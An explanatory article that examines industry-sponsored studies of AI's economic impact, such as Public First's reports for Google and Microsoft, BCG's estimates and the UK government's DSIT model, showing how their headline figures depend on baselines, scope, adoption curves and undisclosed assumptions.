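# What industry-sponsored AI impact studies leave out, and why it matters

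## What is an industry-sponsored AI impact study?

An industry-sponsored AI impact study is a study of how artificial intelligence affects an economy, a public service or the environment that a company selling AI has paid for, helped to write or produced itself. Most of these studies forecast future effects, and most open with one large number, the headline figure, which the press release repeats. They also include opinion polls, stories about customers who use the sponsor's products, a note on method and, often, advice to the country's government. Impact studies of this kind existed before AI became their subject. Google had published them about its products in the UK, the United States and Europe before it commissioned one in 2023 that estimated AI's value to Britain.

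### Who pays and who writes

In the most familiar arrangement, a company pays a consultancy, which does the research under its own name. Google paid Public First, a British research and polling consultancy, for *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), which estimated that AI could bring more than £400 billion in value to the UK economy by 2030. Microsoft later hired the same firm for *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, which estimated an extra £550 billion of GDP by 2035.

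Sometimes a company and a consultancy publish a study together. *New Zealand's Generative AI opportunity* (August 2024), a "joint collaboration" between Microsoft and Accenture, estimates that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) could add NZ$76 billion to New Zealand's annual GDP by 2038. Accenture prepared the analysis and, in the opening disclaimer, rejects all liability for the accuracy and completeness of the information.

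The large AI developers also employ their own economists. In July 2026, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) sorted some 15 million interactions with Google's AI products by occupation, task and country. All eighteen authors work for Google or its laboratory Google DeepMind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a comparable series called the Economic Index. Its March 2026 edition covers one week of Claude use in February (Anthropic, 2026).

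Finally, some consultancies that sell AI services publish their own studies. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated in 2026 that broad use of off-the-shelf AI tools could add around £400 billion to UK GDP over a decade, and that deeper adoption, with specialised tools and redesigned workflows, could bring the total to around £1 trillion. BCG reviewed more than 175 sources, including results from its own client projects, and kept 90 findings that it considered credible. The extra £600 billion in its model comes from the kind of reorganisation that BCG helps clients carry out.

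These forms overlap, and companies describe them inconsistently. Microsoft's *Generative AI*, an article on the company's New Zealand news site, describes the "joint collaboration" with Accenture as a report "commissioned for Microsoft". The disclaimer in Accenture and Microsoft's *Unlocking the Economic Potential of the US Generative AI Ecosystem* (2024) uses both descriptions in one sentence. The label on the cover therefore doesn't reliably show who chose the questions and ran the model.

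### What the numbers measure

Suppose a town has a ferry that takes £6 million a year in fares. A company opens a toll bridge beside it, collects £10 million in the first year, and publishes a study in which it claims the bridge is worth £10 million a year to the town. Meanwhile, the ferry's annual revenue drops to £1 million. The £10 million is a gross estimate, which counts benefits without subtracting costs and losses elsewhere. Subtracting the £5 million the ferry lost leaves £5 million. A full net estimate would also subtract upkeep, noise and the cost of building the bridge.

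That subtraction used last year's fares as the baseline, the level or path against which a study measures a change. A better baseline is an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the bridge. Suppose a new housing estate would have brought the ferry more passengers anyway, raising its fares to £7 million. Crossings now bring in £11 million, so the bridge accounts for only £4 million of that.

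British officials have to reason this way when they propose to spend public money. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual for such proposals, uses "business as usual" to mean what would happen without the proposal. It stresses that this does not mean doing nothing, because people and firms go on adapting. The *Green Book* would class the £7 million as deadweight (outcomes that would have happened anyway) and the £4 million as additionality. It also warns that overestimating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look more attractive than it is.

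A study's scope is the choice of which effects, people, places and years to count, and it determines whether the ferry is included. The bridge company can count only its own toll receipts, and its £10 million figure will still be accurate. The UK government tells its own analysts to include significant costs and benefits for other public bodies, businesses, households and charities. A narrow scope can also hide gains. Toll receipts leave out the twenty minutes that each driver saves, and GDP leaves out much of the value of a free search engine. Public First tried to estimate the value of Google Search by asking people whether they would give it up for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between £1.25 and £500, and arrived at £39 a month for the average adult.

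Many studies express their result as gross value added, or GVA. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, defines this as output minus intermediate consumption, which is the goods and services that producers buy and use up. If the bridge company spends £2 million a year on paint, power and insurance, its GVA is £8 million. GDP is GVA plus taxes on products minus subsidies on them, according to notes from DCMS, the UK's culture department. "Gross" in GVA means that wear on the bridge has not been deducted, and is unrelated to the ferry. A company's revenue, its GVA and the "economic activity" it supports, a phrase with no standard statistical definition, can differ greatly.

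The last term is the caveat, a stated condition or limit on what a figure means. Public First called its £550 billion figure for Microsoft a plausible central estimate "with the right enablers in place", and said that over £150 billion of it would disappear if AI took five more years to spread through the economy. What the figure covers is less clear, because Public First describes it in one place as the contribution of cloud computing and AI together and in another as the contribution of AI. Iscenko and colleagues put the unpaid productivity gains from AI in American homes at roughly $100 billion, on the assumption that it saves people thirty minutes a week on average. Their data do not show whether users saved any time.

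BCG acknowledges that its model does not account for some sectors growing at the expense of others, or for new demand and new kinds of work, and concludes that its estimates are probably conservative. That seems right for the new demand, but it is less clear for the sectors that shrink, because the model leaves out their losses.

### The division of work in Google's 2023 report

Google commissioned the 2023 UK report. Debbie Weinstein, then its managing director for the UK and Ireland, wrote the foreword, and the policy advice appears under the heading "Google's Recommendations". Public First did the rest of the work, which included polling over 4,000 members of the public and 1,000 senior business leaders, building the models, and producing both headline figures. The first figure is the £118 billion of economic activity that Google's products would help to provide in 2023. The second is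 the £400 billion for AI, which is based on a language model's judgements about thousands of work tasks.

Public First also states that it used public information and proprietary sources outside Google, that Google supplied no additional data, and that Google does not endorse any of the estimates.

Even so, much of the arithmetic relies on figures from Google. To value the advertising business, Public First estimated what UK firms spend on Google Ads and multiplied it by eight. That multiplier combines three estimates. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, estimated in 2009 that businesses make $2 for every $1 they spend on the ads. Two academics, Jansen and Spink, estimated in the same year that businesses receive five clicks on their ordinary search results for each click on an ad. Google itself estimates that an ordinary click is about 70 per cent as valuable as an ad click. So £1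 of spending yields £2 through the ads and £7 through ordinary results (0.7 × 5 × £2), which leaves £8 after subtracting the £1 spent. Two of the three estimates therefore came from Google or its chief economist, although Google had already published its part and did not need to supply anything "additional". The published method also does not deduct customers whom one advertiser wins from another, so this part of the total is a gross estimate in the same sense as in the ferry town example.

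Google's refusal to endorse the estimates also means less because Weinstein, its most senior executive in the UK, repeated them in the foreword. Public First wrote that Google's products "help provide an estimated £118 billion in economic activity". The foreword uses a stronger verb and a different noun, saying the products "will create £118 billion in economic value". It also describes the £400 billion as "untapped potential that can benefit everyone across the UK".

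Google also helped set the report's scope. In the final section, Public First says that "Google asked us to look at" what innovation and AI could do about three challenges: access to work for disabled people, cyber security and climate change. All three are problems that AI might ease. It isn't improper for a client to choose the questions, and Public First is open about it. But even before any calculations are made, that choice shapes what readers will take away from the report.

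The recommendations are entirely Google's. It asked the government for a National Skills Service, public research spending consistently above the average for the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and a "UK Research Cloud" that universities, technology companies and the government would build together. It also proposed Innovation Impact Assessments, which could draw on a panel including industry experts to judge how new policies and laws affect innovation. Some of this may well be good policy, but Google has a stake in the last two proposals because it sells cloud computing and is subject to regulation.

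The heading at least makes clear whose advice it is. The successor, Public First's *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* (2026), raises the economic activity figure to £140 billion for 2025 and again opens with a foreword from Google's UK head. Its advice to government, which includes keeping a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", appears under a heading that does not mention Google.

### Why companies publish these studies and governments use them

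Companies give public-spirited reasons for sponsoring these studies. Iscenko and Strand (2026) wrote in *Understanding the AI economy* that society needs evidence-based research to inform its decisions, and that the tools for observing AI's effect on the economy are still a work in progress. Anthropic says it wants to understand the effects as early as possible so that researchers and policymakers have time to prepare.

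Companies also have commercial reasons to sponsor these studies, most of them easy to see. The report that Microsoft commissioned for the UK urges the country to remove planning barriers to data centres and speed up their electricity connections. Directly after that passage is a panel on Microsoft's own £2.5 billion investment in British data centres. In New Zealand, Microsoft announced the Accenture study in a press release, *Generative AI expected to more than double New Zealand's productivity* (2024), which paired the NZ$76 billion with a warning that the country could miss out on at least NZ$33 billion unless it paid more attention to policy, skills and trust in AI. With such a figure, a company can present what it wants from government as a way for ministers to prevent a national loss.

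Governments have often had little besides company research to quote. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026), published more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, acknowledged that the evidence did not yet give "clear answers" to much of what policymakers most need to know. Officials could not say with confidence whether AI was causing changes in employment or pay, which occupations faced the greatest risk, or how many new jobs might offset the losses. The assessment itself draws on company research, citing Anthropic on how people use AI agents, the consultancy McKinsey on falling job adverts, and OpenAI's GDPval evaluation on how well AI models do professional work.

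Official estimates of the economic gain now exist. *AI Skills Boost*, an explainer from the UK's technology department (DSIT), puts the gain from AI adoption at £55 billion to £140 billion of gross value added in 2030 and calls the estimate "highly uncertain". The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI adoption plans* traces that range to OECD work from 2025, two years after Google's £400 billion figure began circulating.

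Sponsors can fairly say that they filled a gap and did so openly. Google and Microsoft are named as funders in the text of their UK reports. Public First describes its methods and, for the 2023 report, lets anyone download the full polling tables. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* explains that its model multiplies the productivity gain per worker by the share of tasks that AI can help with and by the change in the share of firms using AI. A sceptical reader can try other numbers and see how the result changes. Determining whether payment alters findings still requires comparing sponsored with independent work, which disclosure makes possible.

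The in-house economists also argue that nobody else holds the data. No university could have assembled 15 million interactions with Google's products. Iscenko and colleagues thank the prominent academic economists Diane Coyle of Cambridge and David Autor of MIT for guidance and review, although both are also listed on the page for Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*, Autor as a visiting fellow. The team's findings were not all good news for Google's sales department. In the median occupation with any AI use, people use it for only 21 per cent of tasks.

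They also found that attempts to automate a task from end to end make up less than 10 per cent of AI conversations in non-routine cognitive work, and they see no support in their data for the claim that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. That result is convenient for a company selling AI to employers, but the detailed analysis excludes the paid service through which businesses build Gemini into their own software, and Google's agentic coding tools, which do programming work with little supervision. These exclusions matter because, according to the Anthropic research that the UK government cites, people hand over whole tasks to agents more than to chatbots. Iscenko and colleagues list the exclusions, so a careful reader can work out that the finding applies mainly to people typing questions into an app or a search page.

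## How is a headline figure such as £400 billion calculated?

Public First based its £400 billion estimate for Google mostly on saved time. It judged how much working time generative AI could save in each occupation, valued that time using wages, and assumed how quickly the savings would spread. Economists call this a task-based approach because it divides each job into tasks and estimates AI's effect on each one.

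### The basic formula

At its simplest, the approach multiplies three numbers:

share of work exposed to AI × time saved on that work × adoption rate = share of all working time saved

Work is "exposed" if AI could do it or speed it up. In an invented example, everyone in a solicitors' office works 40 hours a week, and 30 per cent of that work, or 12 hours each, is exposed, such as drafting routine letters. AI halves the time this work takes, so anyone who uses it saves 6 hours. If half the staff use it, the average saving across the office is 3 hours, or 7.5 per cent of the working week (30% × 50% × 50%). If only 20 per cent of the staff use the same software, the average saving falls to 1.2 hours, or 3 per cent.

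UK GDP was roughly £2.5 trillion in 2022. If every saved hour produced as much as an average hour does, a 7.5 per cent saving would be worth about £190 billion a year and a 3 per cent saving £75 billion. The Google figure of £400 billion is 16 per cent of GDP. If half of all workers used AI and it halved the time they spent on exposed tasks, 64 per cent of the country's work would have to be exposed to reach that figure. Public First may have used quite different inputs, but it doesn't give them in its methodology.

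### The six published steps

Public First lists six steps. It began with O*NET, a US government database that describes about 17,000 work tasks across some 800 occupations. It then used a large language model to rate how likely AI was to at least halve the time each task takes.

Studies in this field often count a task as exposed to AI if AI could halve the time it takes. Google's *A new report explores the economic impact of generative AI* cites an estimate that close to 80 per cent of US jobs could have at least 10 per cent of their tasks done twice as quickly. The formula uses the share of work exposed, which could be much smaller than the share of jobs. If each of those jobs had exactly 10 per cent of its tasks exposed, and the other jobs had none, only 8 per cent of all tasks would be exposed (assuming equal numbers of tasks per job).

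Public First does not name the language model, print its instructions or mention any check of the ratings against human judgement. It also doesn't explain how it converted likelihoods into a quantity of exposed work, and the choice of method can change the result considerably. Suppose an occupation has three equally important tasks, which the model rates at 90, 60 and 30 per cent. Averaging the ratings makes 60 per cent of the occupation exposed. Counting every task rated above 50 per cent makes it 67 per cent, and raising the cut-off to 70 per cent makes it 33 per cent.

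Next, Public First weighted the tasks within each occupation using O*NET's data on how important, frequent and relevant each one is. The formula requires the hours spent on each task, for which these measures are reasonable but imperfect substitutes. For example, a head teacher's decision to exclude a pupil is extremely important but takes up very little of the year.

Public First then combined the occupations into broader economic categories, weighting each occupation by its share of US employment and its average wage bill. Weighting by wages means that an hour saved for a £60-an-hour lawyer counts three times as much as an hour saved for a £20-an-hour clerk. This treats pay as a measure of what the work is worth, which is conventional and often roughly right. Public First made its own "crosswalk", a table that matches occupations in the US classification to those in the British one, but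 the methodology doesn't include it.

In the sixth step, Public First assumed that generative AI would take 10 to 20 years to have its full economic effect, basing this on earlier general-purpose technologies (inventions that spread through the whole economy, such as electricity).

### Can a reader reproduce the total?

The £400 billion figure can't be reproduced from the methodology, which omits the ratings, the crosswalk, the overall share of work that counted as exposed, the average time saved on that work, the adoption rate in 2030, the GDP figure and the formula that combines them. "At least half" gives only a minimum for the time saved. Somebody could follow the same six steps in good faith and reach £150 billion or £600 billion.

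When the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the government to publish the analysis underlying the figure, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the analysis was "already publicly available" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An outline of the analysis is public, but the numbers needed to check the arithmetic are not.

Readers can still check whether the published results agree with one another. Public First describes the £400 billion as equivalent to an annual growth rate of 2.6 per cent. An economy of £2.5 trillion that grows by 2.6 per cent a year for six years ends up about £416 billion larger. The growth rate is therefore consistent with the £400 billion, which appears to be a yearly gain that the economy would reach by 2030.

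The other results fit less well. Public First says that the £400 billion would bring in £200 billion for public services, but elsewhere in the same report it calculates that an economy 16 per cent larger, which is also about £400 billion extra, would bring in over £150 billion. It also estimates that generative AI could save the average worker more than 100 hours a year. For someone who works 1,610 hours a year (35 hours a week for 46 weeks), 100 hours is about 6 per cent of working time, which would be worth roughly £155 billion across the economy. Reaching £400 billion through saved time alone would take well over 200 hours per worker. The 100 hours may refer to an earlier year or a narrower set of tools, but Public First doesn't explain this in its methodology.

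Later descriptions make it less clear what the figure means. Google and Public First's *AI Works* (2025), a report on a pilot scheme that trained workers to use AI, calls it "£400 billion in annual economic growth by 2030". Read literally, that would mean the economy growing by £400 billion every year. *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* (Stanton, 2025), a summary on Public First's website, gives the figure as a maximum, "up to £400 billion", although the original gave it as a minimum, "over £400 billion".

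The training report adds that up to half of the £400 billion depends on workers adopting AI and using it productively. This is puzzling, because a calculation based on saved working time gives zero if nobody uses the tools, so all of the gain depends on adoption. The other half might come from software that firms run without any individual worker choosing to use it, but the six steps don't separate that software from tools workers choose to use.

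Headline figures can also match only by coincidence. BCG's £400 billion for off-the-shelf tools corresponds to labour productivity rising by about 0.3 percentage points a year. After ten years that comes to roughly 3 per cent, or £90 billion a year in an economy of £3 trillion. BCG's figure must therefore be the sum of ten years of gains, while Public First's £400 billion appears to be the gain in a single year.

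### How a 10 to 20 year effect fits a 2030 headline

The report came out in 2023, seven years before 2030. If the full effect takes 10 to 20 years, only part of it can arrive by 2030, and how much depends heavily on whether one assumes 10 years or 20.

New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users adopt them. Suppose the curve starts at 1 per cent of the full effect in 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and ends at 99 per cent. By 2030, 94 per cent of the effect has arrived if the process takes ten years, but only 29 per cent if it takes twenty.

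For £400 billion to arrive by 2030 on the ten-year curve, the full effect has to be about £425 billion. On the twenty-year curve it has to be about £1.4 trillion, more than half of the UK's GDP in 2022. The £1.4 trillion figure is hard to believe, so the headline probably relies on a pace near the fast end of the range or on a curve of a different shape. *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), Google's announcement of the report, says AI could create the £400 billion "under the right conditions", which would have to include very rapid adoption.

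Adoption has been rapid by at least one measure. The share of British workers who told Public First that they used AI at work rose from 34 per cent in early 2025 to 73 per cent a year later, but the 73 per cent includes anyone who uses it at least once a month. In the same 2026 poll, Public First found that 28 per cent of adults used AI at work every day, and it classed only 15 per cent as advanced users. In the solicitors' example, an adoption rate of 73 per cent gives a saving of 11 per cent, and a rate of 28 per cent gives about 4 per cent.

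The formula needs the share of exposed work on which people actually use AI, and neither number quite measures that. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up one email a month has adopted AI but uses it for almost none of their exposed work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, surveyed American workers about their use of AI task by task and found adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers used it across many occupations and tasks, but within most of those, fewer than half of the workers did. Public First could have used the new polling to revisit its 2023 assumption, but the methodology of its 2026 report for Google lists no economy-wide forecast for AI.

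### From saved time to extra output

The formula gives the number of hours people save. To convert those hours into a headline figure in pounds, an analyst has to assume that people use them to produce extra output.

In the solicitors' office, the average person now does 40 hours of work in 37, so output per hour has risen by 8 per cent. Total output rises only if the office fills the spare three hours with work that a client will pay for. There may not be enough clients, or the court's calendar, which AI has not shortened, may hold cases up. The staff might go home early on Fridays, which benefits them but adds nothing to GDP. Or the partners might let one person in thirteen go and keep output the same, in which case the economy gains only if the people who leave find about equally productive work elsewhere. Bdaily's news report on the launch, *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy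 by £400bn* (2023), noted that the estimate did not take account of the impact on some jobs and businesses.

The estimate also depends on whether firms add capital, meaning buildings, machines and software, as their workers become more productive. Public First's *Korea Economic Opportunity Report 2026 Methodology Note* (2026), which explains similar modelling for Google in Korea, assumes that "capital intensity remains constant" when it converts higher labour productivity into GVA. Suppose that wages make up 60 per cent of an economy's output, the share that the same note uses for research spending. In a standard economic model, workers who become 7.5 per cent more productive with the same capital raise output by only about 4.5 per cent. Output rises by the full 7.5 per cent if firms expand their capital in proportion, but that investment costs money. The 2023 methodology doesn't mention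 capital, so readers can't tell which assumption lies behind the £400 billion.

Estimates can differ enormously depending on these conversions and the choice of inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the gain to US GDP at 1.5 per cent by 2035 and warns that its projections rest on limited early data. The two economies differ, but the gain projected for Britain is about ten times as large relative to GDP and is expected five years sooner.

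### The £550 billion for Microsoft

Public First used the same basic approach for Microsoft, and explained more of it.

| | Study for Google (2023) | Study for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | An unnamed language model | GPT-4, with instructions to reason step by step |
| Test for each task | AI could cut the time by at least half | AI could "significantly reduce" the time |
| Wage data | US employment and wages | UK earnings survey for 2023 |
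| Labour's share of national income | Not given | Taken from official UK statistics |
| Time to full effect | 10 to 20 years, no start date | About 20 years on an S-curve from 2022 |
| Result | Over £400 billion by 2030 | £550 billion by 2035 |

Most of the changes are improvements. British wages are the right weights for a British total, and applying labour's share of income keeps the estimate from including AI speedups in the part of the economy that goes to owners of buildings and machines. Public First also names the research it built on, a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. But the test for each task is vaguer, because one person might take "significant reduction" to mean 20 per cent and another 60.

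A reader can test the result because Public First gives a start date and a duration. On the twenty-year curve described earlier, 80 per cent of the full effect arrives by 2035. If the process takes five years longer, the share drops to 55 per cent, and the £550 billion shrinks by about £170 billion. Public First puts the cost of such a delay at "over £150 billion", so the curve is probably close to the one it used.

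The same curve gives a much smaller figure for 2030, however. With only 29 per cent of the effect in place by then, the gain would be around £200 billion, half of what Public First had estimated for that year in its work for Google. Public First also estimates that AI could save the public sector £12 billion by 2030 and £17 billion by 2035, and says it used the same approach there. The 2030 saving is 71 per cent of the 2035 one. If the whole economy followed that ratio, the gain in 2030 would be about £390 billion, close to the Google figure. Both calculations use only information disclosed in the Microsoft study, but their results differ by a factor of two.

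Public First's figure is an increase in annual GDP. Microsoft's summary, *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows*, also describes it as a £550 billion opportunity "over the next 10 years", which sounds like ten years of gains added together.

### What the task-based approach does well

Despite these limits, assessing tasks is more realistic than asking whether a machine could take over an entire job, as forecasters often did before this approach became common. Their answers were alarming and not very informative, since few jobs consist of one task. In the modelling for Microsoft, AI could automate a majority of tasks in fewer than 4 per cent of occupations. This makes the wholesale disappearance of occupations look unlikely, given the capabilities that GPT-4 was used to rate. Jobs could still be lost, because an office whose staff each save three hours may need fewer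 people.

The approach also covers every occupation in the same way, so analysts can compare one part of the economy with another. Public First found that AI's potential to assist jobs was on average only about 15 per cent lower in the public sector than in the private sector. Comparisons like this are more reliable than the headline total because an error that inflates all the ratings equally largely cancels out.

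Most usefully, the approach separates questions that people can investigate one at a time. Someone who accepts the exposure ratings but doubts the adoption rate can change that number alone, if the study publishes it. Researchers can also compare the ratings with what people do. The usage data that Google published in 2026 covers more than 4,000 work tasks, compared with the 17,000 that Public First's model rated three years earlier. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain "some, but far from all" of the differences in adoption between occupations and tasks. The scores are therefore a rough guide to where people will use AI, but a poor substitute for measuring actual use.

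Some of the errors may make the total too low. A rating from 2023 reflects what AI seemed able to do then, and newer systems can do longer and more complicated work. Public First's study for Microsoft also lists benefits that a count of saved hours mostly leaves out, including new products and faster scientific research. It gives the spreadsheet as an example of something the PC made possible, and nobody could have foreseen it by estimating how much time a computer would save on each existing office task.

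## What is the figure compared with?

The size of a gain depends on what would have happened otherwise. In its 2023 report for Google, Public First estimated that an Android phone saves its average owner over £250. It asked adults which devices they would have to buy if they had no smartphone, and the list included a camera, a sat nav, a torch and an alarm clock. But somebody who couldn't buy an Android phone would probably buy an iPhone, which replaces the same devices. Compared with buying an iPhone, an Android phone saves its owner only the difference in price. That could still be substantial for someone with a £100 Android model, but most of the £250 is the value of smartphones in general.

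### The return of 8 on Google Ads

Advertising raises the same problem with far more money at stake. The multiplier of 8 that Public First applied to British firms' spending on Google Ads follows the method of Google's own reports on the United States. For each £1 spent, it counts £2 from the ads and £7 from free search results, minus the £1:

2 + (0.7 × 5 × 2) − 1 = 8

According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, which accompany the American reports, Hal Varian worked out the figure of 2 from what a large sample of advertisers paid per click. He assumed that advertisers maximise their profits, and so stop buying clicks when one more would cost more than it earns, and arrived at a range of 2 to 2.3. Varian published the method in *Online Ad Auctions* (2009), where he listed both Berkeley and Google as his employers. The ratio of five free clicks to each ad click comes from Jansen and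 Spink's data on Dogpile, a much smaller search engine, where it was 5.3. Google says in its *Methodology* that its economists checked both numbers against internal data, along with its own figure of 70 per cent for the value of a free click, but it doesn't give the results.

Google calls the estimate conservative, and in some respects it is. Treating free clicks as equal to ad clicks would give a return of 11, and using Varian's upper value with the unrounded Dogpile ratio would give nearly 10. Google also leaves out Maps and the money consumers save by finding information more easily.

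The estimate is not as cautious about what would happen without Google. The formula subtracts only the £1, so it assumes that without Google the firm would keep its £1 and lose every customer who came through an ad or a free result. It also assumes that none of them would find the firm through Bing, a local paper or a friend, and that the firm wouldn't advertise anywhere else. Public First's own polling makes this hard to believe. Only 19 per cent of respondents thought it would be difficult to find a different search engine, and businesses ranked word of mouth ahead of online search as a way for customers to find them. Although 31 per cent of businesses said they could not exist without the customers who come from search engines, those businesses don't necessarily depend on Google.

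Suppose other search engines and advertising would have brought in £6 of the £8. Google's contribution is then £2. Public First doesn't say how much of its £118 billion comes from ads, but if firms spent £12 billion on them, the ads would account for £96 billion at a return of 8 and £24 billion at a return of 2. The lower return would reduce the total to £46 billion.

Public First's method also covers Google's payments to websites that carry its ads, British developers' revenue from Android apps, and an assumed return on spending on Google Cloud. The cloud estimate needs a comparison too, because most of those customers could have rented computers from Amazon or Microsoft. The £118 billion total adds advertisers' profits to other firms' revenue. Public First nevertheless describes it as bigger than the "entire economy of Manchester or Birmingham", although statisticians measure a city's economy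 in gross value added (GVA), which is neither profit nor revenue.

### What happened when eBay stopped its ads

An advertiser can find out what its ads achieve by switching some of them off. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, reported that eBay did this in March 2012, when it stopped paying Yahoo and Microsoft for ads shown on searches for terms such as "ebay shoes". The free results brought back 99.5 per cent of the lost clicks, which means that nearly all the visitors eBay had been paying for would have come anyway.

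eBay then tested searches that did not include its name, such as "used gibson les paul". It stopped those ads for 60 days in areas that covered a random 30 per cent of its American traffic, and sales barely changed. Blake and colleagues calculated a return of −63 per cent, so eBay got back 37 cents of each dollar it spent (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −124 to −3 per cent). When they used a conventional statistical method on the relationship between spending and sales, the return appeared to be over 1,400 per cent, even after they adjusted for time and place. People who are about to buy something on eBay are also likely to click on its ads, and the conventional method credits the ads with those sales.

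These results cast doubt on two parts of the Google calculation. The formula adds profits from ads to profits from free results, but eBay's paid clicks on its own name almost entirely replaced free ones. And eBay was buying ads at a loss, which profit-maximising advertisers would not do.

However, the results don't transfer directly to a new bakery. The ads did bring eBay new users, and people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year bought more when they saw the ads. Almost all of an unknown bakery's customers are new. The experiments also measured only short-term effects, and they support the value of free search results, since eBay's visitors used those instead. All three researchers worked at eBay's research lab, so this too is company research, although eBay was buying the ads rather than selling them.

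### The UK government's model

Economists cannot create a control group by withholding AI from part of Britain, so they usually compare AI's effects with a growth forecast. DSIT did this when it estimated that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to UK GVA in 2030.

The starting point was work by economists at the OECD. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the UK over a decade. DSIT used their three scenarios, with slow, medium and rapid adoption. In the medium one, AI adds 0.97 points a year, and the share of firms using it rises from 5 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2034. DSIT needed five equations to turn this into pounds in 2030:

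| What the equation gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption in 2030, six years in | 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^(6/10) | 19.2% |
| Adoption in 2030 as a share of adoption in 2034 | 19.2% ÷ 47% | 40.8% |
| Productivity gain by 2034 | (1 + 0.97%)^10 − 1 | 10.1% |
| Productivity gain by 2030 | 10.1% × 40.8% | 4.1% |
| Gain in GVA in 2030 | 4.1% × £2,840 billion | £117 billion |

DSIT calculated the £2,840 billion baseline by taking the UK's 2024 GVA of £2,568 billion and adding about 10.6 per cent for growth, based on forecasts from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster.

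Google's £400 billion would be about 14 per cent of the same baseline, more than three times the gain in DSIT's medium scenario. That share is also slightly larger than the 13.5 per cent that DSIT calculates for 2034, four years later, in its rapid scenario.

The comparison depends on whether the £400 billion comes on top of ordinary growth. Public First equates it with growth of 2.6 per cent a year, "enough to end the recent growth stagnation". If 2.6 per cent is the growth of the whole economy, it includes the £272 billion of growth between 2024 and 2030 that is already in the government's baseline. That would leave only about £130 billion for AI, close to DSIT's figure. If AI alone supplies the 2.6 per cent, total growth would have to exceed 4 per cent a year. Public First probably means the faster growth, because it attributes the entire £400 billion to AI, but it should have said so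 explicitly.

DSIT's own model is much easier to check, and its outdated baseline has little effect on the estimated gain. DSIT used OBR forecasts from March 2025 but published the model in January 2026. By then the OBR had cut its growth forecasts for most years, as Reuters' *UK OBR downgrades 2026 growth forecast to 1.4%* (2025) reported. With the newer growth rates, the baseline drops to about £2,806 billion and the gain to £116 billion, only about £1 billion less than DSIT's estimate.

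The treatment of the starting year has a larger effect. The OECD growth rates describe a gain that builds up over ten years, so it should be zero in 2024. But DSIT divides each year's adoption by the final level, so the 5 per cent of firms that already used AI in 2024 count towards the gain. The equations would therefore give a benefit of about £28 billion for that year. Counting only the increase in adoption since 2024 reduces the 2030 gain from £117 billion to £97 billion.

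DSIT's adoption curve has the opposite effect on the estimate. Adoption rises by the same proportion every year, so most of the new users come near the end of the decade. Compounding 0.97 per cent for six years would give a gain of 6 per cent, or about £169 billion. The 5 per cent starting point is also uncertain. DSIT read it off a chart by Filippucci and colleagues, who count only firms that use AI in their core business. Because the British survey data weren't comparable with other countries', they estimated the UK's share from its skills, digital infrastructure and mix of industries.

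The baseline may also already include some gains from AI. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, mentions that the IMF's forecasts add gains from AI gradually, as evidence for them appears. If the OBR's forecasts do the same, DSIT has counted part of the gain twice. DSIT doesn't discuss this possibility.

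The government makes a simpler mistake in estimating the benefit of its training programme, AI Skills Boost. DSIT assumes that training 10 million workers will raise their average output of £77,000 by 1 per cent, which comes to over £7.5 billion a year. It calls the figure highly uncertain, but it doesn't deduct anything for workers who would have learned to use AI anyway. If half of the 10 million would have done so, the programme would add less than £4 billion a year.

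### Yearly gains and ten-year totals

A press release could use very different figures for the same effect. Suppose an economy would make £100 of goods a year without AI, and AI adds £1 to output in the first year, £2 in the second, and so on up to £10 in the tenth. AI has raised growth by roughly one percentage point a year, output in the tenth year is £10 higher than it would have been, and the extra output over the decade adds up to £55.

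BCG's estimate of £400 billion to £1 trillion for the UK is a ten-year total, like the £55. According to BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note*, it covers 2027 to 2036 and assumes that adoption rises from 8 to about 76 per cent of firms along an S-curve based on the spread of the internet in Britain. AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity in BCG's lowest scenario and 0.8 in its highest. In the highest scenario, the economy is about 8 per cent larger after ten years, which is roughly £210 billion of extra output in the final year, based on 2024 GVA. So even BCG's £1 trillion implies a yearly gain in 2036 of about half what Public First expected for 2030.

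Consultancies do not always give the higher estimate. BCG's growth rates are also below the OECD's 0.4 to 1.3 points, although BCG sells AI projects and the OECD does not. Oliver Wyman's *How UK businesses can scale AI and boost productivity* is another example, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year.

BCG attributes the gap to the OECD scenarios' assumption of "expanded future AI capabilities". That isn't quite right, because Filippucci and colleagues use "expanded capabilities" to mean extra software built on top of the language models of 2023. A better explanation is that BCG assumes a 15 per cent productivity gain wherever it lacks strong evidence about a sector, while Filippucci and colleagues use 30 per cent everywhere. Some of BCG's other choices raise its result. Where a single source reported a range of gains, BCG took the upper limit, and its adoption rate for 2036 is well above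 the 60 per cent in the OECD's fastest scenario for 2034. BCG also states that its result is not a GDP forecast.

### How far independent estimates differ

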